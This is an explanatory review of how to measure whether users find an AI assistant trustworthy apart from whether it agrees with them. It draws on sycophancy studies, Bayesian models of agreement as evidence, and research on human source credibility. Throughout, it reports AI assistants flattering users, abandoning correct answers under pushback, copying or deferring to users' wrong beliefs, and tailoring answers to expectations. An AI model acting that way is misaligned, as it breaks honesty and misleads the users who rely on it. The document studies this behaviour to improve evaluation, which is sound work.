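# Measuring Whether Users Find an AI Assistant Trustworthy, Apart From Whether It Agrees With Them

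## Agreement, trust, trustworthiness and quality

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. The companies that build them and the researchers who study them often judge them by asking users to rate an answer, say how much they trust the assistant, or choose between two replies. These ratings are cheap to collect and come from the people the product is for. But people tend to give higher ratings to an assistant that takes their side, so a high rating may reflect reliability, agreement with the user, or both.

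*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. One assistant replies that the scientific consensus strongly rejects any such link. Another mentions various theories, calls the picture "complex and still debated" and asks what the user would most like to understand, without confirming or correcting the belief. Suppose the user scores both replies from 1 to 7, giving the first 3 for both trust and quality and the second 6 for both. The user need not be vain to do this, since as far as they can tell, the first assistant got a fact wrong and the second did not. But anyone who read the scores as a measure of how far each assistant deserves trust would rank the two in the wrong order.

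Here, an assistant is trustworthy to the extent that its answers deserve to be relied on because they are accurate, candid and not slanted to please. Perceived trustworthiness is the user's judgment of this, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. The one in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an assistant that explains Reddit posts, includes the statements "This AI assistant is honest" and "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind", along with others about expertise. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes trust in an assistant's ability (competence trust) from trust in its motives (alignment trust). *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) makes a similar distinction between performance trust and moral trust, and treats response quality as a separate rating.

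Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that a person trusts a system only if they also accept some risk in depending on it. Many questionnaires ignore this condition. On this account, asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an answer, for example by changing one's own answer to match it. It can be right or wrong in a given case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on "appropriate reliance", which means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. It notes that a person may highly trust a system that aligns with them without having assessed its advice. Answer quality is how accurate, complete, clear and to the point a single answer is, whereas trustworthiness is a property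 of the assistant across many answers.

Any of these can be high while another is low. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed one version of a model to put accuracy before agreement. Under repeated challenge from a simulated user it finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, against 59.6% for the default version, yet people who discussed policy questions with it gave it 3.73 out of 5 for trust, against 4.26 for the default. (The instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so the cause of the lower rating is unclear.)

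People can also rely heavily on an assistant they find untrustworthy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an assistant argued for the wrong answer on four questions in a row, and participants saw the correct answer each time. On a fifth question, 61% of them still switched to its answer. Afterwards, they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7. Participants had already been unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The 61% therefore overstates the assistant's influence, though it is still well above what one would expect from a rating of 2.5.

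Examples are enough to show the remaining combinations. A user may think highly of an assistant's tax advice but still pay an accountant because a mistake would be expensive. An assistant that tells all users they are right will give an excellent answer when a user is right, even though the assistant isn't trustworthy. A trustworthy assistant may also give a poor answer, such as an honest "I can't tell from this photograph."

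### Kinds of agreement

Agreement is the match between what an answer asserts or endorses and what the user already believed, preferred or had done. The simplest kind is agreement with a factual claim, such as a user's belief that Nice is the capital of France, an example from *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Agreement with an opinion concerns a view that can't be settled by looking it up, such as the view that a four-day week should become the standard. A user may also want agreement with a self-assessment. In another case from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, five doctors have found the user healthy, but the user is sure that something is wrong and that the doctors are incompetent or hiding it. Agreement can also concern conduct, as when a tenant plans to open several accounts and destroy a landlord's ratings online after the landlord ignored black mould for six months and the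 tenant's daughter developed breathing trouble.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' example of a good reply to the tenant calls the daughter's illness awful and says that the anger makes sense. It then distinguishes warning other tenants, which is legitimate, from posting fake reviews. The reply therefore gives validation, which is approval of a user's feelings, conduct or work, without agreeing with the tenant's plan. Validation and agreement overlap for conduct, since approving of what somebody did is both, but they are easy to separate for feelings. Warmth and politeness differ from both because they are matters of tone and manner. A reply can agree curtly ("Yes, correct") or say no in a friendly, tactful way.

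In practice they often occur together. Cheng and colleagues found that models validated the user in 72% of replies to open-ended requests for advice, compared with 22% for human advisers. A study that compares an ordinary assistant with a blunt one therefore changes several things at once.

A single piece of advice can agree with a user in one respect and disagree in another. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with three AI advisers. One adviser recommended the decision that the person's values favoured, but gave reasons based on a competing value. Another used the person's own values to argue for the opposite decision, and a third matched the person on both. Participants chose to consult the adviser that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, about eight to ten percentage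 points more often than either of the others. This is weaker evidence than it appears that people prefer advisers who disagree with their decisions, because the researchers inferred the favoured decision from a values questionnaire, and participants may have favoured the other option in the dilemma itself. Still, a user who says "the assistant agreed with me" could be referring to its decision or its reasons, and people may care more about the reasons.

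### What researchers count as sycophancy

By one of many definitions, sycophancy is agreement, validation or praise given to please the user when the facts do not warrant it. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours in them along two dimensions. The first is whether a behaviour concerns the user's position (a checkable claim or a subjective view) or the user as a person (their traits or emotions). The second is whether it is explicit, like open praise, or implicit, like leaving out an awkward fact. The number of papers in each cell of the resulting grid shows which behaviours have received the most attention, though one paper can appear in several cells.

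| | Checkable position | Subjective position | Personal traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

These differences change how models rank. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model in one published test, which challenges models' factual answers, but as the least sycophantic in *ELEPHANT*, which tests advice and moral judgment.

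Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or a neighbouring topic to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed much less about what counts as sycophancy. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 would mean that any expert could stand in for any other. The average over all 106 had a reliability of 0.960, mostly because it combines so many ratings; the standard formula gives 0.96 for 106 raters with an individual reliability of 0.184. The field's average opinion is therefore stable, although individual researchers differ widely from it.

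Abandoning a correct answer after the user objects was rated the most sycophantic behaviour, at 2.13. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, affirming feelings whether or not appropriate scored 1.40, omitting feedback that might hurt scored 0.39, and a generally positive tone scored −0.64. Behaviour towards a user's position drew similar average ratings whether it was explicit (1.13) or implicit (1.20). Behaviour towards the person was rated as sycophantic when explicit (1.15) but hardly at all when implicit (0.14). That last contrast is somewhat fragile, since it lost statistical significance when the researchers treated all negative ratings as zero.

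Two of the less prominent items matter more for measuring trust. Experts placed a model that corrects a wrong answer after pushback at −0.14, which is practically neutral, and a model that agrees with accurate beliefs at −0.59, although both behaviours are good. Some experts may have read "non-sycophantic" as "not applicable", and five reported being unsure about that end of the scale. Others apparently find agreement a little suspect even when the user is right.

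### Correctness crossed with agreement

Evaluators can address that suspicion by recording whether each answer is correct and whether it agrees with the user. For a question with two possible answers, this gives four combinations, each of which also determines whether the user was right.

| | Answer agrees with the user | Answer disagrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | User was right. Ideal trust score: high | User was wrong. Ideal trust score: equally high |
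| Answer incorrect | User was wrong. Ideal trust score: low | User was right. Ideal trust score: equally low |

An ideal score therefore depends on whether the answer is correct (the row), not on whether it agrees with the user (the column). A rater with the answer key can tell whether an answer is correct, but an ordinary user can see only whether it agrees with them and has to guess whether it is correct from whatever else they know.

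Judged on accuracy alone, two equally accurate answers deserve the same score whether or not they agree with the user. Candour complicates this slightly. An assistant that only flatters never disagrees, so a correct disagreement is better evidence of candour than a correct agreement, and an incorrect agreement raises a suspicion of flattery that an incorrect disagreement does not. If an ideal score favoured either, it would favour disagreement, whereas users tend to favour agreement.

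A test needs to include users who are right as well as users who are mistaken. If every user is mistaken, an assistant that contradicts everybody will get full marks. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) presents models with both incorrect and correct user beliefs. It uses the correct ones to check whether instructions against sycophancy do damage when the user is right. Talking a patient out of a sound medical decision can be as serious as endorsing a bad one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the two kinds of error inappropriate pushback and inappropriate agreement, and they estimate the harm of each separately.

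Many claims don't fit cleanly into either row of the table. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use seven labels, including "partially valid", "unsupported", "contested", "religious or value-based", and "unverifiable" for reports such as "My boss yelled at me today". When a claim is contested or rests on values, it has no correct verdict, so agreeing with the user counts as neither an error nor a success.

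An assistant can still deserve more or less trust on such questions. It may support a view with true facts or with false ones, such as invented productivity figures for a user who favours a four-day week. It may give the strongest reasons on the other side or leave them out. It may also apply the same standards whichever side the user takes, and researchers can test this without deciding who is right. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 accounts of personal conflicts in which Reddit readers had cleared the writer of blame, and had a model retell each one from the other party's point of view. They then asked models for a verdict on both versions. On average, the models cleared the narrator in both versions in 48% of cases.

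That figure probably includes some honest verdicts, since each narrator chooses which facts to include and a fair reader could believe each version in turn. Consistency is also not enough to earn trust. An assistant that always favoured the same political party would pass a both-sides test while misreporting the evidence every time, so the test must be used together with the check on supporting facts.

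### Three meanings of "independent of agreement"

A researcher who says that a trust score is independent of agreement could be claiming any of three things, and they are different targets.

The weakest claim is that the trustworthiness score does not correlate with agreement. Across the answers that users happened to receive, those that agree with the user and those that disagree have the same average score. A stronger claim is that agreement has no causal effect on the score. If only an answer's agreement with the user's position changes, while its correctness and style stay fixed, the score stays the same. This means Δ = 0, where Δ is the agreement effect, the change in score caused by switching from disagreement to agreement. The last claim allows agreement to change the score, but only by the amount it would for a rational user who knows how often they are right. If W is this warranted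 agreement effect, the target is Δ = W.

Agreement can correlate with ratings without affecting them. Suppose a user is right on 80 of 100 two-choice questions and an assistant on 90, with unrelated errors. They will agree on 74 questions, and the assistant will be correct on 72 of those (97%). They will disagree on 26, and the assistant will be correct on 18 (69%). A rater who has the answer key and marks only for correctness will therefore give the agreeing answers higher marks on average. Requiring zero correlation here would mean requiring the rater to mark correct answers down. Agreement can also raise scores while the correlation stays at zero, if the agreeing answers in the sample happened to be vaguer and lost marks for it.

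The choice between Δ = 0 and Δ = W depends on what the rater knows. If the rater has the answer key, agreement provides no further information about accuracy, so W is zero and the two targets are the same. For a user who lacks the key but is usually right, disagreement is evidence that the assistant is wrong and gives them some reason to rate it lower. A score with Δ = 0 would ignore that evidence.

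A score can meet any of these targets without measuring trustworthiness. If every user ticked 4 on every form, the scores would neither correlate with agreement nor be affected by it, and they would be worthless. The missing requirement comes from Jacovi and colleagues, who hold that trust is warranted only if trustworthiness causes it. Their test is to measure trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. If the score does not change, something other than the model's reliability is producing it.

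## When agreement is good evidence that a source is reliable

A user who can't check an answer can still compare it with their own opinion. There is a respectable argument for trusting sources that match that opinion, even though doing so looks circular. If the user is right more often than chance and the sources reach their answers independently of the user, accurate sources will agree with the user more often than inaccurate ones. A user who keeps count can then tell them apart without ever seeing the correct answers. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) states this argument and its main condition, that the user and source don't share biases and the source doesn't tailor its advice to the user.

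### The two-option case

Take questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. The user is right with probability p and the source with probability q, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right, which has probability pq, and also when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). So

P(agree) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q.

The right-hand form shows that agreement rises linearly with the source's accuracy, with slope 2p − 1. For a user who is right 70% of the time, the slope is 0.4, so two sources whose accuracy differs by 30 points differ by only 12 points in how often they agree with the user. For example, a source with 90% accuracy agrees on 66% of questions, and one with 60% accuracy agrees on 54%.

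One agreement therefore favours the better source by 0.66/0.54, or 1.22 to 1. If the user knew the truth, one correct answer would favour it by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1. Not knowing the truth weakens the evidence from disagreement even more. A known error would favour the worse source by 4 to 1, but a disagreement favours it by only 1.35 to 1. A user who knows only whether the source agrees with them needs roughly 100 questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of a source that really is better, compared with about 13 for a user who learns the correct answers.

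Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments show that agreement can be weak evidence of an adviser's accuracy. Their participants were right 71% of the time when judging which of two boxes held more dots, so a simulated adviser with 80% accuracy would agree with them on 62.6% of trials, and one with 60% accuracy on 54.2%. On history questions, participants were right only 59% of the time, so an adviser with 80% accuracy would agree with them on 55.4% of questions, and one with 59% accuracy on 51.6%. Hardly anyone could notice that gap of under four points in the 15 questions they had with each adviser. Without feedback, participants chose the more accurate adviser 57% of the time in the dots task and showed no reliable preference for it on the history questions.

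Agreement is stronger evidence of reliability when a question has more options, because two parties who are both wrong are less likely to pick the same wrong answer. With four options, and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the user who is right 70% of the time agrees with the two sources on 64% and 46% of questions, so one agreement favours the better source by 1.39 to 1. If most errors fall on one popular misconception, agreement is much like agreement on a two-option question.

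### How often the user is right

The same calculation for other users shows how much depends on their own accuracy.

| User's accuracy (p) | Agreement with the 90% source | Agreement with the 60% source | Odds for the better source after one agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.74 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 1.22 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 1.41 to 1 |
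| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 to 1 |

Agreement with a user who is guessing is not evidence that a source is reliable. If the user is right less than 50% of the time, agreement is evidence against the source, and the user should prefer one that contradicts them. Few people do worse than chance overall, but they can on particular topics. Someone who gets 64 of 80 ordinary questions right, and 6 of 20 questions that have a popular but false answer, is right 70% of the time overall. On those 20 questions, the source that agrees with them more is likely to be the worse one. The user from the previous section who believes that vaccines cause autism may well be right about most things, but that would not help them judge an assistant's answers about vaccines.

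Users also have to estimate p, and they may get it wrong. A user who is right 70% of the time but believes the figure is 90% will treat each agreement as 1.41 to 1 evidence for the better source, when it is only 1.22 to 1. The error compounds, so after ten agreements in a row the user will hold odds of 32 to 1 in favour of that source, when only 7 to 1 is justified.

### Sources that copy the user

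A source that copies the user's answers always agrees with the user, however accurate it would be on its own, and is right exactly as often as the user is. A user who does not suspect copying will think it is the most accurate source. One assistant in Naveed and Fain's study comes close to this. It was instructed to back down when challenged and to "defer to the user anyway" if the user's answer conflicted with its own knowledge.

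A watchful user can detect a source that always copies their answers. Even a source that is never wrong disagrees whenever the user is wrong, so in the long run it agrees with a user who is right 70% of the time on only 70% of questions. The chance that it agrees twenty times in a row is less than one in a thousand. Suppose a user initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the source copies, and splits the remaining 90% equally between the two honest sources. After three straight agreements, the user's estimate of the chance of copying should rise to 33%, and after ten, to 93%. Beyond some point, further agreement should make a user more suspicious.

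Partial copying is harder to spot. If a source with 60% accuracy copies the user on 26% of questions and answers the rest independently, it agrees with the user 66% of the time, as often as the honest source with 90% accuracy. The copying raises its accuracy slightly, to 63%, because the user is more accurate than the source. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites measurements from 2025 in which models agreed with a user's stated wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average. That figure is not a copying rate, because the models would have got some of those questions wrong anyway, and current models may behave differently. Still, a model wouldn't have to copy users very often to reach 26%.

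Copying the user makes a source's agreement weaker evidence of reliability, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from disagreement, because copying never produces disagreement. If both sources copy half the time and the user knows it, one agreement favours the better source by only 1.08 to 1, while one disagreement still counts against a source by 1.35 to 1.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explains why copying develops in firms where supervisors judge workers subjectively. As the blog Overcoming Bias describes it in *Why Yes Men*, a boss has a rough estimate of some number and wants an employee to work hard on a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate, so the employee has a reason to guess that estimate and move towards it. A user who rates an answer they can't check is in the boss's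 position. Prendergast finds that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. By the same reasoning, agreement is better evidence that an assistant is reliable if its developer has not trained it on users' ratings.

Honest sources can also fail to be independent. A source might make all of the user's 30 mistakes per hundred questions and ten more of its own. It would then be right 60% of the time but agree with the user on 90% of questions, far more than the honest 90% source does. This can happen without flattery, for example if the user and the source have read the same misleading articles.

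An assistant that says only true things can still let the user's beliefs determine which ones it mentions. Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all the numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and a chatbot showed them another sequence that fitted the rule. When the chatbot picked sequences that also fitted the participant's guess, 8.4% of participants found the rule. With an unmodified GPT-5.1, 5.9% did. Among those who saw random even numbers, chosen without regard to their guess, 29.5% did. Sequences chosen to contradict the guess led 14.1% to the rule, but the difference from 8.4% could be due to chance. The random sequences seem to have helped because they didn't depend on the user's guess. An assistant that sets out to contradict the user still bases its choices on the user's view, as a flattering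 one does.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that a rational user who treats such tailored examples as independent evidence will grow more confident in their guess without getting closer to the truth. Knowing about the tailoring is only a partial defence. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated perfectly rational users talking to a chatbot that sometimes chose the reply that best supported their latest opinion. Users who allowed for this became almost certain of something false less often than unsuspecting users, but some still did.

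### When the answer is an estimate

Many questions have numerical answers, such as what a repair will cost. On these questions, accurate sources do not always agree with the user more often than less accurate ones. Whether they do depends on what a source does when it is unsure.

Suppose the truth varies around the user's expectation with a variance of 1. A good source takes a reading of the truth whose error has a variance of 0.5, and a poor source takes one whose error has a variance of 3. If both report their readings unadjusted, the good source's reports vary around the user's expectation with a variance of 1.5 and the poor source's with a variance of 4. A report close to the user's expectation is then more likely to have come from the good source. But a poor source that knows it is poor, and starts from the same expectation as the user, will give its own reading little weight and report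 something near that expectation. If both sources adjust in this way, the variances are 0.67 for the good source and 0.25 for the poor one, so a report close to the user's expectation is more likely to have come from the poor source.

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) builds a theory of AI assistants on this second case. In its model, a company wants its assistant to look as reliable in the user's field as it does in the company's advertising. If users check every answer equally often, the company does best by exaggerating, or pushing answers further from what the user expects. Sycophancy benefits the company only if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, because agreeable answers are then less likely to be checked. The theory takes users' checking habits as given, and the paper has no data on them. But it shows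 that an assistant can shift its answers towards what the user expects without any reward for agreement, and that users contribute to this when they check only the answers that surprise them.

### Reputation, echo chambers and small biases

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) makes an argument about news that is similar to the two-option argument. A consumer who does not know how good a news outlet is will rationally infer higher quality when its reports match what they already expected. Suppose a consumer is 80% sure of something. Using the formula above with 0.8 in place of p, a perfectly informed outlet will confirm it with probability 0.8, and an outlet that is right 70% of the time will confirm it with probability 0.62. A confirming report favours the well-informed outlet by 1.29 to 1, and a contrary report favours the less accurate one by 1.9 to 1. Outlets that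 want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports towards what their customers believe, even though this can leave everyone worse off. The model predicts less slant when consumers receive independent evidence about the truth.

Martinez and Tenev (2020), in *Optimal Echo Chambers*, go further and argue that it can be rational to seek out like-minded sources. In their model, a person can hear one report and decides in advance how far it may be from what they expect. Nearby reports are more credible because inaccurate sources' reports scatter more widely, but the person would learn more from distant ones if they were true. With the variances from the repair example, equal numbers of good and poor sources, and sources that report their readings unaltered, the best limit is about 2.35 standard deviations of the person's own uncertainty. This wide limit excludes about 5% of the good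 sources' reports and 24% of the poor sources'. A report within it has a 55% chance of being from a good source, up from 50%.

At least with these numbers, the argument justifies a mild preference for familiar views. It also assumes that a source's errors are unrelated to the errors in the person's own belief. Martinez and Tenev note that someone who found that a news report cited the primary source behind their own belief would want to disregard the report. The assumption also fails for an assistant that infers the user's opinion from the question and adjusts its answer accordingly.

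In both of these models, the consumer's expectations are sound. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025) study what happens when those expectations are slightly wrong. People in their model face a long series of factual questions, such as how well masks work or how much fraud an election involved, and never learn the true answers. On each question, they form a view by their own reasoning and then see a source's report. Over time they learn how strongly their views correlate with the source's reports, and they use this to infer the source's accuracy. They know that their reasoning is noisy, but they are wrongly certain that it is not politically biased.

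Let a be the accuracy of a person's reasoning, meaning its correlation with the truth, and let b be its bias, meaning its correlation with the conservative position on questions where that position has no systematic relation to the truth. Let α and β be the same quantities for the source. The observed correlation between person and source is then aα + bβ. Someone who believes that b is zero will divide this by a to get the source's accuracy, and so will arrive at

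perceived accuracy = α + bβ/a.

The last term is the mistake, and dividing by a makes it large when the person's own reasoning is weak. Take someone whose reasoning has an accuracy of a = 0.2 and a bias of b = 0.1. A neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 correlates with their reasoning at 0.12, and a like-minded partisan source with an accuracy of 0.3 and a bias of 0.7 correlates with it at 0.13. After dividing by 0.2, the person credits the neutral source with an accuracy of 0.60 and the partisan one with 0.65, more than twice its true accuracy. They would rate an equally accurate source with the opposite bias at −0.05, slightly worse than useless. If the person's own accuracy were 0.5, they would rate the like-minded source at 0.44, well below the neutral source's 0.60.

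Gentzkow and colleagues show that someone with no yardstick they trust could never learn whether a source tracks the truth, ignores it or reverses it, so people can't solve the problem just by putting less faith in their own reasoning. Using more varied sources doesn't reliably help either, since seeing every source at once can reduce disagreement between people, leave it unchanged or increase it. When people in the model are also unsure of their own accuracy, they never end up underconfident, and the biased ones often end up overconfident. They assume their reasoning is unbiased, and they reconcile that assumption with what they observe by concluding that their reasoning is more accurate than they had thought. These results are theoretical and describe where beliefs settle after a very long run of questions. The amplification still matters for ratings of AI assistants, because people consult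 assistants most on subjects where their own accuracy is low.

### Computing the warranted agreement effect

An evaluator can use the two-option formula to get a benchmark for W, the part of the agreement effect that a rational user would also show. If the 70% user thinks an assistant is equally likely to be 90% or 60% accurate, one agreement should raise the probability that it is 90% accurate from 50% to 55%, and one disagreement should lower it to 42.5%. W is the difference between those two results, 12.5 percentage points. If the user instead estimates the assistant's accuracy, the estimate should be 76.5% after an agreement and 72.8% after a disagreement, so W is under four points.

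The same comparison is much more informative about the individual answer, which is 87.5% likely to be correct if it agrees with the user and 56% likely if it does not. Agreement should therefore affect a user's rating of the answer's quality a good deal, but their rating of the assistant's trustworthiness very little. If a single answer changes both ratings by the same amount, inference probably doesn't fully explain the change, unless the user thinks that any given assistant is either nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

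To compute W, an evaluator needs the user's accuracy on the topic, measured with questions that have an answer key. They also need the range of accuracies the user might reasonably expect from an assistant, and an estimate of how often assistants copy users or share their errors. The rating has to be on a scale that can express a probability, because no formula gives the rational gap between a 4 and a 6 on a seven-point scale.

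It is also worth asking users how often they think they are right. A user who is right 70% of the time but believes it is 90% will put the probability that the assistant is the better one at 59% after an agreement and 30% after a disagreement. That is an effect of 29 points, even if the user has no liking for agreement. If such a user showed an effect of 35 points, 12.5 would be warranted, about 16 would come from overconfidence, and the remaining 6 or so would need another explanation, such as the pleasure of being agreed with.

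Evaluators can also choose questions for which W is zero. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, asked about 1,000 Americans for numerical guesses that they thought were equally likely to be above or below the truth. Each participant then saw a message saying that the truth was higher, or lower, from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and judged which source had sent it. Because p is 0.5 by the participants' own account, the message gives a rational person no information about its source. Participants nevertheless thought messages that suited their political party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source, and none of that gap is warranted. The gap measures the effect of what people would like to be true. It can't show how they respond to agreement with a belief they already hold, because the design deliberately removes such agreement.

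Some evaluators may prefer to remove the influence of agreement entirely, for example by adjusting scores until agreeing and disagreeing answers have the same average. For users with no other cue, this would discard all their evidence about which source is better. If the 70% user puts 100 separate questions to each of the two sources, the better source will agree with them more often about 95% of the time. After the adjustment, choosing between the sources by their scores would be no better than chance. The adjustment loses less information when users are less accurate. For people who are right only 55% of the time, the better source agrees with them more often in about 64% of cases.

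## How agreement affects the credibility of human sources

In the late 1940s and early 1950s, the psychologist Carl Hovland led a group at Yale that studied why people believe some speakers more than others. The group divided credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise is how far listeners think a speaker is in a position to know the truth, and trustworthiness is how far they think the speaker will tell it. Trustworthiness in this sense covers only honesty and motive, whereas a trustworthy AI assistant must also be accurate.

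In the Yale experiments, researchers kept a message the same and changed its supposed source. In 1951, Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students an article about whether atomic submarines were feasible. Some students believed that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written it, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, a net 23% of students moved towards the article's conclusion when the source was credible and 7% when it wasn't. Four weeks later, the difference had largely disappeared.

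Oppenheimer had the advantage over *Pravda* in both expertise and honesty. A 1952 experiment by Hovland and Wallace Mandell focused more on motive. Students heard a speech in favour of devaluing the currency, either from a university economist or from the head of an importing firm who stood to gain from devaluation. They thought the importer was less fair, but the two speakers changed about the same number of minds.

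In these experiments, the audience knew who was speaking, and the researchers measured what it then believed. Users rating an AI assistant work in the opposite direction. They read an answer, compare it with what they already think, and then judge the source. Research on human sources has also studied this direction, and its results need to be compared with the warranted agreement effect.

### Opinions on the expert's own subject

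A doctor's opinion about a disease is some evidence of whether the doctor understands it, so it is reasonable for agreement to have some effect on a source's credibility. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, asked 1,500 American adults to imagine a friend who was thinking of reading a book on a disputed issue. Each book's author was a fictional professor with a doctorate from a leading university. Participants saw the author's photograph, university post and degrees, along with an excerpt, and said whether the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The author's credentials were the same for all participants, but the excerpt took one position for some and the opposite position for others.

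When the author described the risk of climate change as high, 88% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted the author as an expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values, who tend to doubt that climate change is dangerous. The pattern reversed when the author described the risk as low. The researchers found similar divisions over nuclear waste and carrying concealed handguns.

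Rational readers could also divide in this way. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the climate risk is low. Based on the credentials alone, the reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the author is a real expert, who would be right 95% of the time, and a 10% chance that the author is a weak one, who would be right 60% of the time. By the two-option formula, the reader's estimate that the author is a real expert should rise to 93% if the author agrees and fall to 75% if the author disagrees, a warranted effect of 18 points. If the reader were instead 99% sure that the risk is low, disagreement should lower the estimate to 57%.

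The percentages that Kahan and colleagues report can't show whether participants went further than this, because they are shares of people who accepted the author. If everybody needed to be 80% confident before saying yes, a fall in confidence from 90% to 75% would turn every yes into a no. Kahan and colleagues also inferred agreement from participants' general values, so some participants probably held the opposite view on the issue itself.

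The study does show that at least one group was overconfident, because two groups with opposite views can't both be right 90% of the time about the same question. That group was rating experts lower on the basis of an unreliable belief. Kahan and colleagues found in a survey that members of each group tended to think most scientists agreed with their group. If people use a belief to decide who is an expert, and then treat those experts' support as new evidence for the belief, they count the belief twice.

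*Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026) compared the effects of agreement and credentials on trust. Its 1,776 participants read the biography of an invented researcher who had written a bestselling book about abortion. The researcher was either a physician with a long research record or a mechanical engineer who had hardly worked on the subject, and was described as pro-choice, pro-life, or with no stated view. According to *Why we choose the wrong expert on purpose*, a summary from UC Irvine, the lead author's university, agreement affected trust more than twice as much as credentials did. Participants trusted an engineer who shared their view as much as a physician whose view they didn't know, and they trusted a physician with the opposite view no more than an engineer.

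That ratio doesn't measure irrationality, because abortion is largely a question of values. A medical degree settles little on such a question, and someone looking for guidance may reasonably want an adviser who shares their values. Another result from the same experiment is harder to justify, because participants who agreed with the researcher also rated the researcher's degree as more relevant and the experience as more extensive than the biography warranted. This is a halo effect, in which one favourable impression spreads to ratings of separate qualities. The researcher's degree and years of work are the same whatever the researcher thinks about abortion, so agreement should have almost no effect on those ratings.

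### Scientists judging studies

Training in weighing evidence doesn't remove the effect. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) first tested graduate students in the sciences, who rated research reports more highly when they agreed with the conclusions. According to *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students’ Reasoning*, the students did not criticise the reports they disagreed with especially harshly. Koehler concluded that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly when they like its result, and look for faults when they don't. In their theory, Cheng and Reshidi assume that users of AI assistants have a similar habit.

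Koehler then sent a questionnaire to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, with a made-up report of a "ganzfeld" telepathy experiment, in which a person under mild sensory deprivation tries to identify an image that somebody elsewhere is looking at. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), the reported result was either positive or negative, and the methods were either good or bad in such respects as randomisation and the separation of the two people. Both camps rated studies more highly when the results agreed with their views. The sceptics did so somewhat more, although that difference was only marginally significant. Comparisons between the camps are weak because only 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied, or roughly 74 and 39 people, spread over at least four versions of the report.

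Koehler's own analysis suggested that the scientists' behaviour might be defensible. For example, a sceptic who is certain that telepathy doesn't exist might think that one in ten studies of this apparent quality has a hidden flaw that guarantees a positive result, and that a sound study will produce one by luck 5% of the time. The sceptic's estimate of the chance of a hidden flaw should then rise from 10% to 69% after a positive result and fall to zero after a negative one. A sceptic who rated both studies equally sound would be ignoring good evidence.

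This defence covers only flaws that the report doesn't reveal. If the report describes how the experimenters randomised their trials, the result can't make that procedure better or worse. Koehler found that agreement had more influence on general verdicts, such as overall methodological quality, than on specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. We would expect this pattern if scientists were reasoning about hidden flaws, but we would also expect it from a halo effect, because a general quality is easier to inflate than a specific one.

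Other studies of research evaluation found similar effects. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome before reading about it. Those who predicted correctly rated the study's methods more highly. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, gave hypothetical findings to students and psychologists, and found that prior beliefs influenced the psychologists more. This could be bias, or psychologists may have better reasons for their expectations. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how often each group's expectations were correct.

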